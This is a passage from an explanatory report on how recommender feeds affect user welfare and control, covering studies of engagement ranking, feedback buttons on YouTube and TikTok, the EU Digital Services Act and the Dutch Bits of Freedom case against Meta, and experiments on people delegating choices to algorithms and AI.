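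Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, the user watches 11 videos instead of 10 and her gain rises from 5 to 6. As *p* rises further, she watches more videos but gains less, and her gain reaches zero at nearly 19 videos. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only up to *p* = 0.5, and the platform doesn't know where that turning point is.

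The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones and that she can predict how much she will gain from a visit. Both assumptions are debatable. Someone who meant to watch one video and watched five may have enjoyed the evening. The mathematics can't show whether they did, so researchers have tried asking people.

### Asking users what they wanted to see

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 US Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

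The effects below compare Twitter's ranking with the chronological list. They are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement-based ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
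| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.06 would mean that a tweet picked by the engagement-based ranking beat a chronological one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, the chronological one would win about 55 times in 100. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, but by users' own account its selection was only slightly better overall and was worse for political tweets.

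Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by what they said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that gave people what they say they want might therefore please them more but show them fewer opposing views.

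This simulation drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's ranking had already picked. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study also measured only people's reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed the ranking for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

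Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether engagement misleads partly because people choose hastily. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list recommended by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a timer that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a much less stressful timer. Participants with more time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For rushed participants, the difference was 3.1 points.

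A ranking algorithm that the researchers trained on the rushed choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films. One trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher. A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less support to the idea. The men showed no statistically significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller when they were rushed. The algorithm trained on their rushed choices still favoured their own group more (3.3 places, compared with 1.9), but it's hard to attribute that difference to haste, because rushing did not measurably increase favouritism in the men's choices.

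Agan and colleagues also examined two of Facebook's rankings: News Feed, where people scroll through friends' posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported thinking harder about friend suggestions than about posts. The researchers then recorded the first 60 posts in the feeds of 662 American users and asked them to rate how much they wanted to see each friend's post. News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher than the ratings alone would explain. Own-race posts in the bottom quarter of the ratings appeared nearly as high as other posts in the second quarter. The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions they recorded for 436 users. The same pattern appeared in India between Hindus and Muslims.

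The two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how fast people use them, so this comparison is only suggestive. It also partly conflicts with the Twitter results, because ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism by race on Facebook but showed Twitter users more posts from their own political side. People may regret a snap preference for their own race but still want, after careful thought, to avoid their political opponents.

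Platforms could ask users for feedback more often, but few people fill in surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, so engagement remains the main target.

### Clicking with the next list in mind

A listener may skip a song she likes because she expects the service to respond with twenty more like it. She is trying to influence future recommendations, so a service that treats the skip as evidence of dislike will misjudge her taste.

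For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people change their behaviour to influence what a recommender shows them. They recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The player actually chose every song at random, so any difference in behaviour between these groups had to come from what they believed about the algorithm.

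Participants who thought likes mattered most liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. A group given no such information fell roughly in between. Participants may partly have been doing what the experimenters seemed to want, but the instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, and people who read them still used likes less than the uninformed group.

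The researchers had also told half of the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These participants gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes per session than the others, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm faster, although the promise of recommendations may also have made them more interested in the task.

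In the survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they do similar things on real platforms. Some use a private browsing window or keep separate accounts for different moods. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) also found, in a large online survey, that people choose content partly to influence what they will see later. Survey answers can't show how often people do this, and the music experiment lasted only a few minutes, so neither shows how much of the data on a real platform is affected.

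Haupt and colleagues model the first stage of using a service, when it has no data on a new user and she knows that it is tracking her choices. In this model, users exaggerate how their tastes differ from everyone else's. A jazz fan might avoid a hit song she enjoys because nearly everybody plays it and playing it would make her taste look average. This burdens people with unusual tastes most. A talk abstract from the Linde Institute lists three remedies that the researchers propose. One is to tell users that the service will ignore universally liked content when making recommendations, so the jazz fan could play the hit without affecting what the service recommends to her.

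Steering a recommender is harder for a user who can't fully control her own behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer who distracts her. As in the model with two sets of preferences, she decides deliberately whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long she continues. Suppose she listens for 30 minutes whenever she starts on the singer and 10 minutes when she starts on calm music. A service that maximises listening time will offer the singer unless she turns him down more than two thirds of the time, and she loses some enjoyment each time she does.

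Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. If each refusal leaves her worse off by 2 and the service changes after five refusals, she has lost 10 by then. If every later recommendation is worth 1 more to her, she comes out ahead only after ten of them. In Shirali's full model, this number also depends on other users, because the service has to infer what kind of listener she is. Users end up serving the service's interests unless they plan far enough ahead to make it serve theirs. Shirali shows that a small chore, such as an otherwise useless extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to plan, because it lets them signal dislike without having to stop listening.

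Users could also help each other. A recommender that looks for a few broad patterns in everyone's ratings may discard a small group's tastes because those tastes explain little of the data. It will then show the group popular items they dislike, and since it rarely shows them anything else, it doesn't learn what they prefer. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows that if enough majority users rate the minority's favourites highly, the minority's recommendations can improve without anyone else's getting worse. The result is theoretical and relies on many people giving high ratings to things that don't interest them.

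### When a biased list is still worth using

The shopper may still be better off with a ranking than without one. Suppose the shop has thousands of kettles that would leave her anywhere from $0 to $20 better off, with every amount equally common, and that examining one takes 90 cents' worth of her time. If they are in random order, her best plan is to keep looking until she finds one worth at least $14. If she has found one worth exactly $14, another look has a 30 per cent chance of finding a better one, which would be worth $3 more on average. The expected gain is therefore 90 cents, the same as the value of the time it takes. On average, she will examine 3.3 kettles, using $3 worth of time, and buy one worth $17, for a net gain of $14.

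If the platform puts kettle A first, she examines one kettle and gains $19.10. If it puts B first for the sake of the commission, she still gains $16.10. The platform could steer her to a kettle worth as little as $15 and she would still do slightly better than with a random list. This is the laptop customer's position again, where letting a biased assistant choose was better than choosing without his knowledge. (Few shops would offer a random list, though. If she could sort the kettles by price or customer rating, she would need less help, and it would take less bias to cancel the benefit.)

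The Twitter study probably understates the value of ranking because its participants had already done much of the searching when they chose whom to follow. This made the chronological list a good alternative to the ranked one. Someone browsing a shop's full catalogue has no such preselected list.

Competition can limit how far a platform steers people. A shop whose ranking leaves the shopper with $16.10 can't keep her for long if a rival's ranking would leave her with $18, provided she finds out and can switch easily. The video platform made its videos as moreish as the user would tolerate, which left her with no gain. If she could gain 3 by spending the evening on a rival platform, the first platform would have to cut *p* from 5/6 to 2/3, and she would watch 12 videos instead of 15. Competition has this effect only if she chooses between platforms deliberately. If she opens an app out of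 habit, the platforms may compete on moreishness instead.

The source of revenue matters too. A platform that sells advertising earns more from each extra video, including the ones the user regrets, but one that charges a flat subscription doesn't. In the example, the subscription platform could charge up to 5 per visit for videos with no moreishness, but only 1 when *p* is 0.8, so it has a reason to offer her the better evening. Cancelling is also more likely to be a considered decision than watching one more video, so it is better evidence of what she wants. Milli and colleagues cite a method by Agarwal and others that uses return visits similarly, to judge whether recommendations served people's considered preferences. But a subscription service may use viewing time to predict who will cancel, and if its engineers then train the ranking to increase viewing time, they are optimizing the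 original proxy again.

Rothschild and colleagues argue that funding search through advertising was a design choice, and that AI agents could make subscriptions more viable and push firms to compete on how well they satisfy people's preferences. They do not estimate how much users would gain. They also describe a theoretical risk that people will stop exploring for themselves if an agent's suggestions look good enough, in which case the market would lose a source of information about which products are good.

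## How much control do users of feeds and recommenders keep?

Users who stop exploring on their own leave more of their choices to the ranking. Researchers can measure how much control users give up by looking at how much of their viewing starts from a recommendation, how many change a setting, and how much that change affects what they see.

### How much viewing starts from a recommendation

The best-known figures are old and come from the companies. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who both worked at Netflix, wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* that recommendations influenced about 80 per cent of the hours people streamed. In 2018 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that more than 70 per cent of viewing time on YouTube came from its recommendations.

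If an app opens on a recommended feed, nearly everything people watch there starts from a recommendation. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) audited TikTok's "For You" page, which is the app's home screen. TikTok starts guessing a new user's interests from how long she watches each video, and it tells users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". If close to 100 per cent of viewing on TikTok started from a recommendation, that would mostly reflect how TikTok designed its app.

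The share also doesn't account for what people would have watched without recommendations. Suppose a viewer watches 100 hours of films a year, 80 of them after a recommendation. The recommender changed all 80 hours if she would have found none of those films on her own, but only 20 if she would have searched for the films that filled the other 60. The only way to tell these cases apart is to remove the recommendations and see what she watches.

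### When platforms switch off the ranking

Several platforms have given some of their users a roughly chronological feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the results from published papers, leaked documents and a workshop that included people from seven large platforms.

| Experiment | Effect of a roughly chronological feed |
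|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 3% less time after 10 days, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time on average over three months |
| Twitter, from 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

People used the services less without the ranking, but in 2020 Facebook's users still spent about four fifths as much time there as before. The ranking therefore accounts for much less of the time people spend than a share of 70 or 80 per cent might suggest. These figures don't show whether users were worse off without the ranking, since they may have regretted some of the extra time they spent with it.

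The 2020 figures come from Guess and colleagues (2023), who worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the US presidential election. The chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. A 70 per cent increase would raise a share of 2 per cent to 3.4 per cent. The ordinary feeds combined predicted engagement with measures of quality that pushed some posts down, so users who were moved to the chronological feed lost some of that filtering.

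Political attitudes hardly changed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, large changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as polarisation or well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, a very small effect. They caution that platforms may still affect society. Publishers adapt what they write to the ranking, and an experiment that changes the feed for a few readers can't detect that.

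Another criticism, made in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024), is that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed during the study, so the chronological feed may have compared less favorably than it would have at another time.

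A later experiment suggests that switching off a ranking may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards more conservative positions on some issues, while those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was off.

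### How many people change a setting

Most of the platforms at the workshop said that at most a few per cent of their users use controls that affect ranking. This excludes following and unfollowing accounts, which largely determines what people see on some networks. According to 2022 research at Twitter, between 1 and 10 per cent of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. At Facebook, a 2022 analysis found that people gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

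These figures are several years old, and Cunningham and colleagues do not name the platforms that the workshop's figures come from. Regulators don't seem to have better data. Fabbri (2026) notes in *Ineffective by design* that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to a non-personalised feed.

When few people turn a setting on, it is hard to interpret that figure without knowing what they would do under a different default. Massachusetts's lawsuit against Meta quotes an internal company document from 2021 about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn the setting on themselves, 0.72 per cent did so, but 35 per cent left it on when Meta turned it on for them.

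If the two groups of users were alike, about 65 per cent of people wanted to see the counts enough to bring them back, and fewer than 1 per cent wanted to hide them enough to find the setting. The remaining 34 per cent or so kept whatever Meta had chosen. Someone who saw only the figure of 0.72 per cent might conclude that almost everybody was happy with visible counts. That was probably true of most people, but for about a third there is no sign of a preference either way. (Hiding likes is a simpler matter than changing how a feed works, so the proportions could be quite different for ranking.)

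Controls that few people use can still affect everyone else. When Facebook trained a model on the posts people dismissed and used the model's predictions to help rank posts, the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent, and users were more likely to say that posts were worth their time. The few who use these controls therefore do some monitoring for the rest. Some also abuse this influence by reporting posts they want the platform to suppress.

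### What YouTube's buttons do

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons work. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reported on 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube.

In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals. The fifth group had a placebo button that did nothing, and the sixth had no button. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 of the volunteers rejected 30,314 videos.

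Mozilla counted a later recommendation as bad if it resembled a video that the same person had rejected. Research assistants compared about 44,000 pairs of videos, and a machine learning model assessed the rest of the 163 million pairs. Mozilla gives these results for the pairs that people assessed:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
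| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The most effective signal prevented 43 of every 100 bad recommendations that people would otherwise have received. "Not interested", which sounds like the obvious signal to use, prevented 11.

This was a demanding test, because one press had to keep away all similar videos. Mozilla concedes that it isn't clear a single press should do that, and someone who rejects a video about knee surgery might only want a better video on the subject. A YouTube spokesperson told MIT Technology Review (2022) that the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable defence, but it means YouTube did not offer a button for avoiding a topic altogether.

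Many users had noticed that the buttons did little. Mozilla also surveyed 2,758 people, and 39.3 per cent felt that YouTube's controls made no difference to their recommendations, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*. People who answer a survey about controlling YouTube are probably more frustrated with it than most users.

### Telling TikTok to stop

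Kaplan and colleagues got stronger results from TikTok's "Not Interested" button, using automated accounts on simulated Android phones. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You page, watching only those on its topic. The cooking account got 89 cooking videos out of 200, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. The figures were 89 and 3 for sports betting, and 76 and 3 for fitness.

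The researchers then made copies of these accounts. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok about each video and sent it again in the name of a new account, which gave the new account the same history. Copies with identical pasts could then behave differently, so any large difference in their feeds had to come from what they did next. In a first test with cooking, the copies scrolled through another 200 videos each:

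| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of its feed about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no interest in cooking. Reaching it took fewer than ten presses of the button per account, although the button is hard to find because a user has to open the share menu or hold a finger down on the video. In ten of 15 further runs across the three topics, the button reduced unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did. There was no significant difference in the other five.

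The feed could also revert. After 200 videos of signalling disinterest in a topic, one account from each pair started watching it again while the other continued as before. Kaplan and colleagues called it a relapse if the first account then received significantly more videos on the topic than the second. This happened in 11 of 15 runs when the account had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 when it had used the button.

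It isn't clear that TikTok should prevent this. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again most likely wants to see them. But someone trying to give up betting may have pressed the button because she expects to watch any betting video that appears. Under the model with two sets of preferences, her deliberate instruction should then outweigh her later viewing, but TikTok can't easily tell these two people apart. Relapses were least common for sports betting.

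The 11 per cent reduction on YouTube and the fall from 30.5 to 4.75 per cent on TikTok aren't directly comparable because they use different comparison groups. The TikTok figures compare automated accounts that pressed the button every time with an account that was still watching cooking videos. Mozilla compared volunteers with others who had also rejected videos but whose button didn't work. Skipping is probably the closest equivalent on TikTok, and the button still cut cooking videos by 70 per cent compared with skipping. TikTok's button may work better than YouTube's, at least for a user who presses it every time. Real people have several interests and press less reliably. Kaplan and colleagues add that a button's effect can be statistically significant and still fall short of what users expect.

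### A legal right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some control. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use. A platform that offers several ways of ranking must also let users choose between them and change that choice at any time, with a control that is "directly and easily accessible". Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option without profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes this option as, roughly, a version that is not personalised. Platforms don't have to make this option the default.

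The Act also lets platforms decide what the alternative feed contains. When the rules took effect in 2023, The Star reported in *Europe is cracking down on Big Tech* that Meta would show posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, while TikTok would fill its For You page with videos that were popular locally and around the world. For a user with unusual tastes, TikTok's version might be worse than no feed at all. Sitra, a Finnish public fund, wrote in *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms* that Snapchat's version probably met the legal requirements but was "as bad an experience as possible". Someone who tries such a feed and returns to the personalised one may still object to profiling.

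Platforms must also pay outside auditors to check their compliance. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes the accounting firm EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram. The auditors inspected each service and confirmed that users could select and change their preferred ranking at any time, and that the control was easy to reach. The two reports are nearly identical. As quoted, neither audit checked whether users could find the control or whether it changed their recommendations.

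A Dutch court later reached a different conclusion about the same services. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in 2025, after complaining to the Irish regulator in April. It argued that the non-profiled feeds were hard to find and that Facebook and Instagram switched users back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, which gives the claimant's side, adds that people who chose a non-profiled feed lost direct access to features such as private messages.

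On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a non-profiled feed across sections and sessions, and to make that option easier to reach in several parts of the apps. As Fabbri recounts, the court reasoned that a user who chooses this feed does so deliberately, and that opening another section is not a deliberate decision to reverse that choice. Making her choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue". In Fama and Jensen's terms, Meta had been treating the opening of another section as her approval of a ranking she had already rejected.

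Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months, but it made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Because of technical problems, about 4 per cent of users were due to wait until mid-March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach that limit after 100 days of non-compliance.

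The judges did not accept all of Bits of Freedom's arguments. It argued that Instagram users would not understand that a small downward arrow beside "For You" led to other feeds, but the judges found the symbol familiar enough. They also disregarded its complaint about missing features because it had not properly based a claim on that complaint.

The appeal judgment is weaker authority on what the Act requires than it may appear, because Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the Act shortly before the hearing. The judges therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* reported that Meta was confident it complied and would contest the ruling in full proceedings. Meta has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check how the lower courts applied the law without reassessing the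 facts. In August 2026, Bits of Freedom wrote in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* that it had used Meta's apps more than ever in recent months to find out whether the company was obeying the orders.

### Asking for a feed in plain words

Most controls offer a short list of choices written by the platform. In October 2024, DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* found that Meta's users could block keywords or pick from a narrow list of reasons for disliking a post, and that TikTok offered much the same filters. Someone who wants fewer videos that make her feel unfit, but still wants recipes and running routes, can't easily express that with keywords.

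Language models let users ask for this directly. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which shows American users the topics it has inferred they like in its short videos and lets them type in what they want to see more or less of. In February 2026 Threads, another Meta service, added "Dear Algo", which adjusts users' feeds for three days after they write a public post asking for more or less of something. This time limit suits someone following a football tournament better than someone trying to avoid betting.

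It is uncertain whether many people will write such requests. Some participants in the 2024 workshop thought that an assistant that understood ordinary language could get more people to use controls, because users' wishes are too varied for a fixed menu. Others pointed out that people who rarely press a button may be even less likely to write a request.

In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 interviewees a mock-up of TikTok with extra controls. Users could change how much weight the system gave to five kinds of data, such as their searches or their friends' activity, and could make it rely more on recent behaviour or on long-term habits. A diary showed how their actions had altered their recommendations. The participants wanted this kind of influence, but they tried the controls in a guided session where using them was the task.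 Interviews like these can't show whether people would still use the controls a month later.

Some networks let users choose the ranking itself. On Bluesky, a user can switch between feeds that other people have built, so she can replace one recommender with another without leaving the network. This makes her much more like the ranking's principal than a Facebook user is. *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (Hof, 2026) describes a German court ruling that named Bluesky and Mastodon as positive examples of networks that could keep the legal protection given to services that host other people's posts. Hof thinks the court misunderstood how Bluesky's feeds work but that its reasoning about user control could still be useful. If other courts adopted that reasoning, platforms would have a legal reason to give users more control, even if few users asked for it.

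### Why so few people use the controls

The simplest explanation for low use is that people are content. The experiments give this some support. People spent more time on ranked feeds and, in the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall. Most users who lost their like counts also restored them. But in a 2024 YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61 per cent wanted platforms to stop profiling people by default, and 9 per cent were opposed. However, People v. Big Tech, which commissioned the poll, campaigns against such profiling, and respondents could support the proposal without giving up anything they enjoyed.

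Some users clearly don't use controls because they don't know about them. One platform at the workshop had shown that steps such as prompting users or displaying a control on every post could increase use up to tenfold. People who already knew about a control and were content without it would have little reason to start using it when it became more visible. But an increase from 0.5 to 5 per cent would still leave 95 per cent of users not using it, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation either.

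It is hard to tell whether users neglect a control because it takes effort or because it does little, since they weigh the effort against the result. Suppose a user gets 20 unwanted videos a month and takes two seconds to skip each one. If pressing "not interested" prevents 11 per cent of them, it saves her about four seconds a month, roughly the time it takes to find and press the button. She might reasonably never use it, even if she dislikes her feed. A control that prevented 80 per cent would save her 32 seconds a month, and would be worth more to her if the videos also upset her. The same calculation applied to Facebook's chronological feed before the Dutch ruling, when users had to make the effort again at every visit.

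Contentment seems to explain much of the low use of controls, but usage figures overstate how content people are where a control is hidden, resets itself or has little effect. Non-users also include people who tried a button once and saw no change, and people who like having a control but never intend to use it. The size of each group probably varies by control.

The Dutch orders make it possible to test one of these explanations. Since January 2026, Facebook and Instagram have saved Dutch users' choice of feed, while users elsewhere in the EU still have the older design. If having to repeat the choice was the main obstacle, the share of Dutch users on the non-profiled feed should have risen relative to Belgium or Germany. Publicity about the case could also raise that share, but its effect should fade over time, unlike the effect of a saved choice. Meta presumably has the data to make this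 comparison.

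## Do people hold back from distrust or from a wish to decide?

Someone who opens a ranked feed has already handed over most of the selection, and taking it back requires effort. With an AI agent or an investment service, the user usually has to choose to delegate, and many people decline even when the system would probably choose better than they would. They may think the system performs badly, they may dislike letting an algorithm decide however well it performs, or they may want to make the decision themselves, in which case they would turn down a human expert too. Publishing the system's accuracy addresses only the first reason.

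### Telling the reasons apart

Suppose a woman can win £10 by picking the right one of two boxes, and knows that she is right half the time. An experimenter offers to let someone else pick for her and varies how often that person is right. If she cares only about money, she accepts whenever the other person is right more than 50 per cent of the time. If she accepts only at 70 per cent or above, she turns down offers worth up to £2 more, on average, than her own choice. Economists call that £2 a control premium, the expected gain a person gives up in order to make a decision personally. These experiments pay out real money, so participants who refuse a better offer reduce their expected winnings, which they would not do by refusing in a questionnaire.

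The experimenter then repeats the offers with an algorithm in place of the person.

| Lets a person choose at | Lets an algorithm choose at | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | She wants to decide, or doubts both success rates |
| 50% | 70% | She dislikes or distrusts algorithms |
| 75% | 65% | She wants to decide, and is warier of people than of algorithms |

Only the second row shows algorithm aversion in the strict sense of choosing a human over an algorithm known to perform at least as well. In the third row, she gives up £2.50 to avoid a human delegate and £1.50 to avoid an algorithm. Unless she enjoys having algorithms choose for her, her wish to decide is worth at most £1.50 to her, and the other £1 she gives up to avoid a human must come from something she dislikes about relying on people.

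These interpretations depend on what she believes. If she wrongly thinks she picks the right box 65 per cent of the time, holding out for 70 per cent costs her only 50p by her own reckoning, and most of her apparent control premium is overconfidence. Careful experimenters therefore ask people how accurate they think they are. It is harder to ensure that people believe the success rates quoted to them for someone else.

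### What people will pay to decide

*The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016) reports a similar experiment without AI. Its 26 participants first chose between pairs of coloured shapes 120 times, believing that hidden rules made some shapes better than others. There were no rules, and everyone was right half the time. In the second part, they saw an adviser's success rate and fee before each choice and could let the adviser, supposedly an earlier participant, choose for them. In some rounds a right choice won £10, and in others a wrong choice lost £10.

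People would have earned more by delegating in half of the rounds, but they delegated in only about 30 per cent. They kept more than 40 per cent of the choices they should have delegated, and delegated only 3 per cent of those they should have kept. Choosing for themselves was worth £5, but on average they were willing to delegate only once the adviser was worth £7.53 to them. The difference, £2.53, was their control premium. The average participant would therefore have turned down an adviser who was right 90 per cent of the time and took £2 for each right choice, which would have been worth £7.20. When people stood to lose money, the premium was £2.85.

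Overconfidence doesn't explain these figures. Participants put their own accuracy at 49.9 per cent on average, and adjusting for each person's estimate changes the premiums by only a penny. Disbelief in the advisers' stated accuracy is a more serious possibility, because someone who has searched 120 pairs of shapes for a rule might well doubt that anyone could be right 90 per cent of the time. However, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report that participants seemed to know they were making costly choices, which would be unlikely if they had dismissed the advisers' figures. A second experiment with 25 other people produced even less delegation. Both samples were small and mostly young, so the size of the premium is less certain than its existence.

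The wish to decide also depends on whether people are asked before or after they have made a choice. Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022), in *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?*, gave online workers $2.25 and a series of investment problems. The workers could pay $0.25 to use their own choice, or they could take the choice of "Pat", another worker whose decisions were typical of the group, for free. People seeing a problem for the first time let Pat decide 55 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people who had already solved it and could only keep their earlier answer or take Pat's.

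A third arrangement helps to explain the difference. These participants had also solved the problem before, but if they turned Pat down, they had to choose again. From their behaviour, Dykstra and colleagues attribute about a third of the 24-point gap to experience with the problem and two thirds to a wish to avoid making a decision. People apparently like having chosen more than they like choosing. An AI agent that offers to book a hotel before a traveller has looked at any may therefore get a yes that it would not get an hour later, when she has a favourite. (Pat was a person, so this is an extrapolation, but a wish to avoid deciding should apply to software too.)

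### Aversion and appreciation

Research on delegating to algorithms began with the idea that people distrust them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people avoid algorithms once they have seen them make mistakes, even if the algorithm outperforms a human. In 2018 they reported that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its answers, even slightly. *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, found in 2019 that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement.

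These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm aversion* that people in the appreciation research had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. That research was also about advice, which leaves the decision with the person, so someone could welcome an algorithm's estimate and still refuse to let it act. The 2018 result suggests that people value deciding, since being able to make small changes increases their control more than it increases the algorithm's accuracy. Some other early studies gave participants less information about the algorithm's expertise than about the human's, so any preference for the human may simply reflect that difference.

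A single mistake can put people off using software because they judge it as they would judge a person. A person who can't count the letters in a short word probably can't help much with a tax return, but a language model might fail at the first and do well at the second. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people treated an AI's failures at tasks that are easy for humans as strong evidence about its general performance. Some participants then made poor decisions about whether to use it. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, potential users lost trust after seeing unhelpful answers that a person would have been unlikely to give. Equally unhelpful answers that seemed more human reduced trust less. Apparent dislike of algorithms may therefore start as a mistaken belief about performance, which better information could correct.

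### A person or a machine?

In more recent experiments on hiring and forecasting, with real payments, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025, *Delegating in the Age of AI*) asked the same participants about a human agent and an AI agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which corresponds to the third row of the table. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that what looks like algorithm aversion may be mostly a general preference for making one's own decisions. That is probably right for their participants, though people who doubt any claim about someone else's performance would behave the same way.

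Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, found in three studies that people would rather delegate to an AI than to a human, especially when they stood to lose money. They link this to social risk, the risk of depending on another person who might be careless or selfish. People may not take a software failure as a betrayal. It is less certain that losses matter. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no difference between gains and losses with human advisers, and a larger experiment on charity donations found none with AI or human delegates.

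That experiment is more surprising because it involved a moral decision, where surveys usually find the strongest objections to AI. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked 800 people, mostly students, to choose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Depending on their group, participants could also delegate the choice to an AI or to another participant. They knew almost nothing about the delegate. Of those offered the AI, 17 per cent delegated, compared with 6.75 per cent of those offered a person.

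A second study of more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States repeated the choice and added groups who made it only hypothetically.

| Delegate on offer | Delegated a hypothetical choice | Delegated a real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| An AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |

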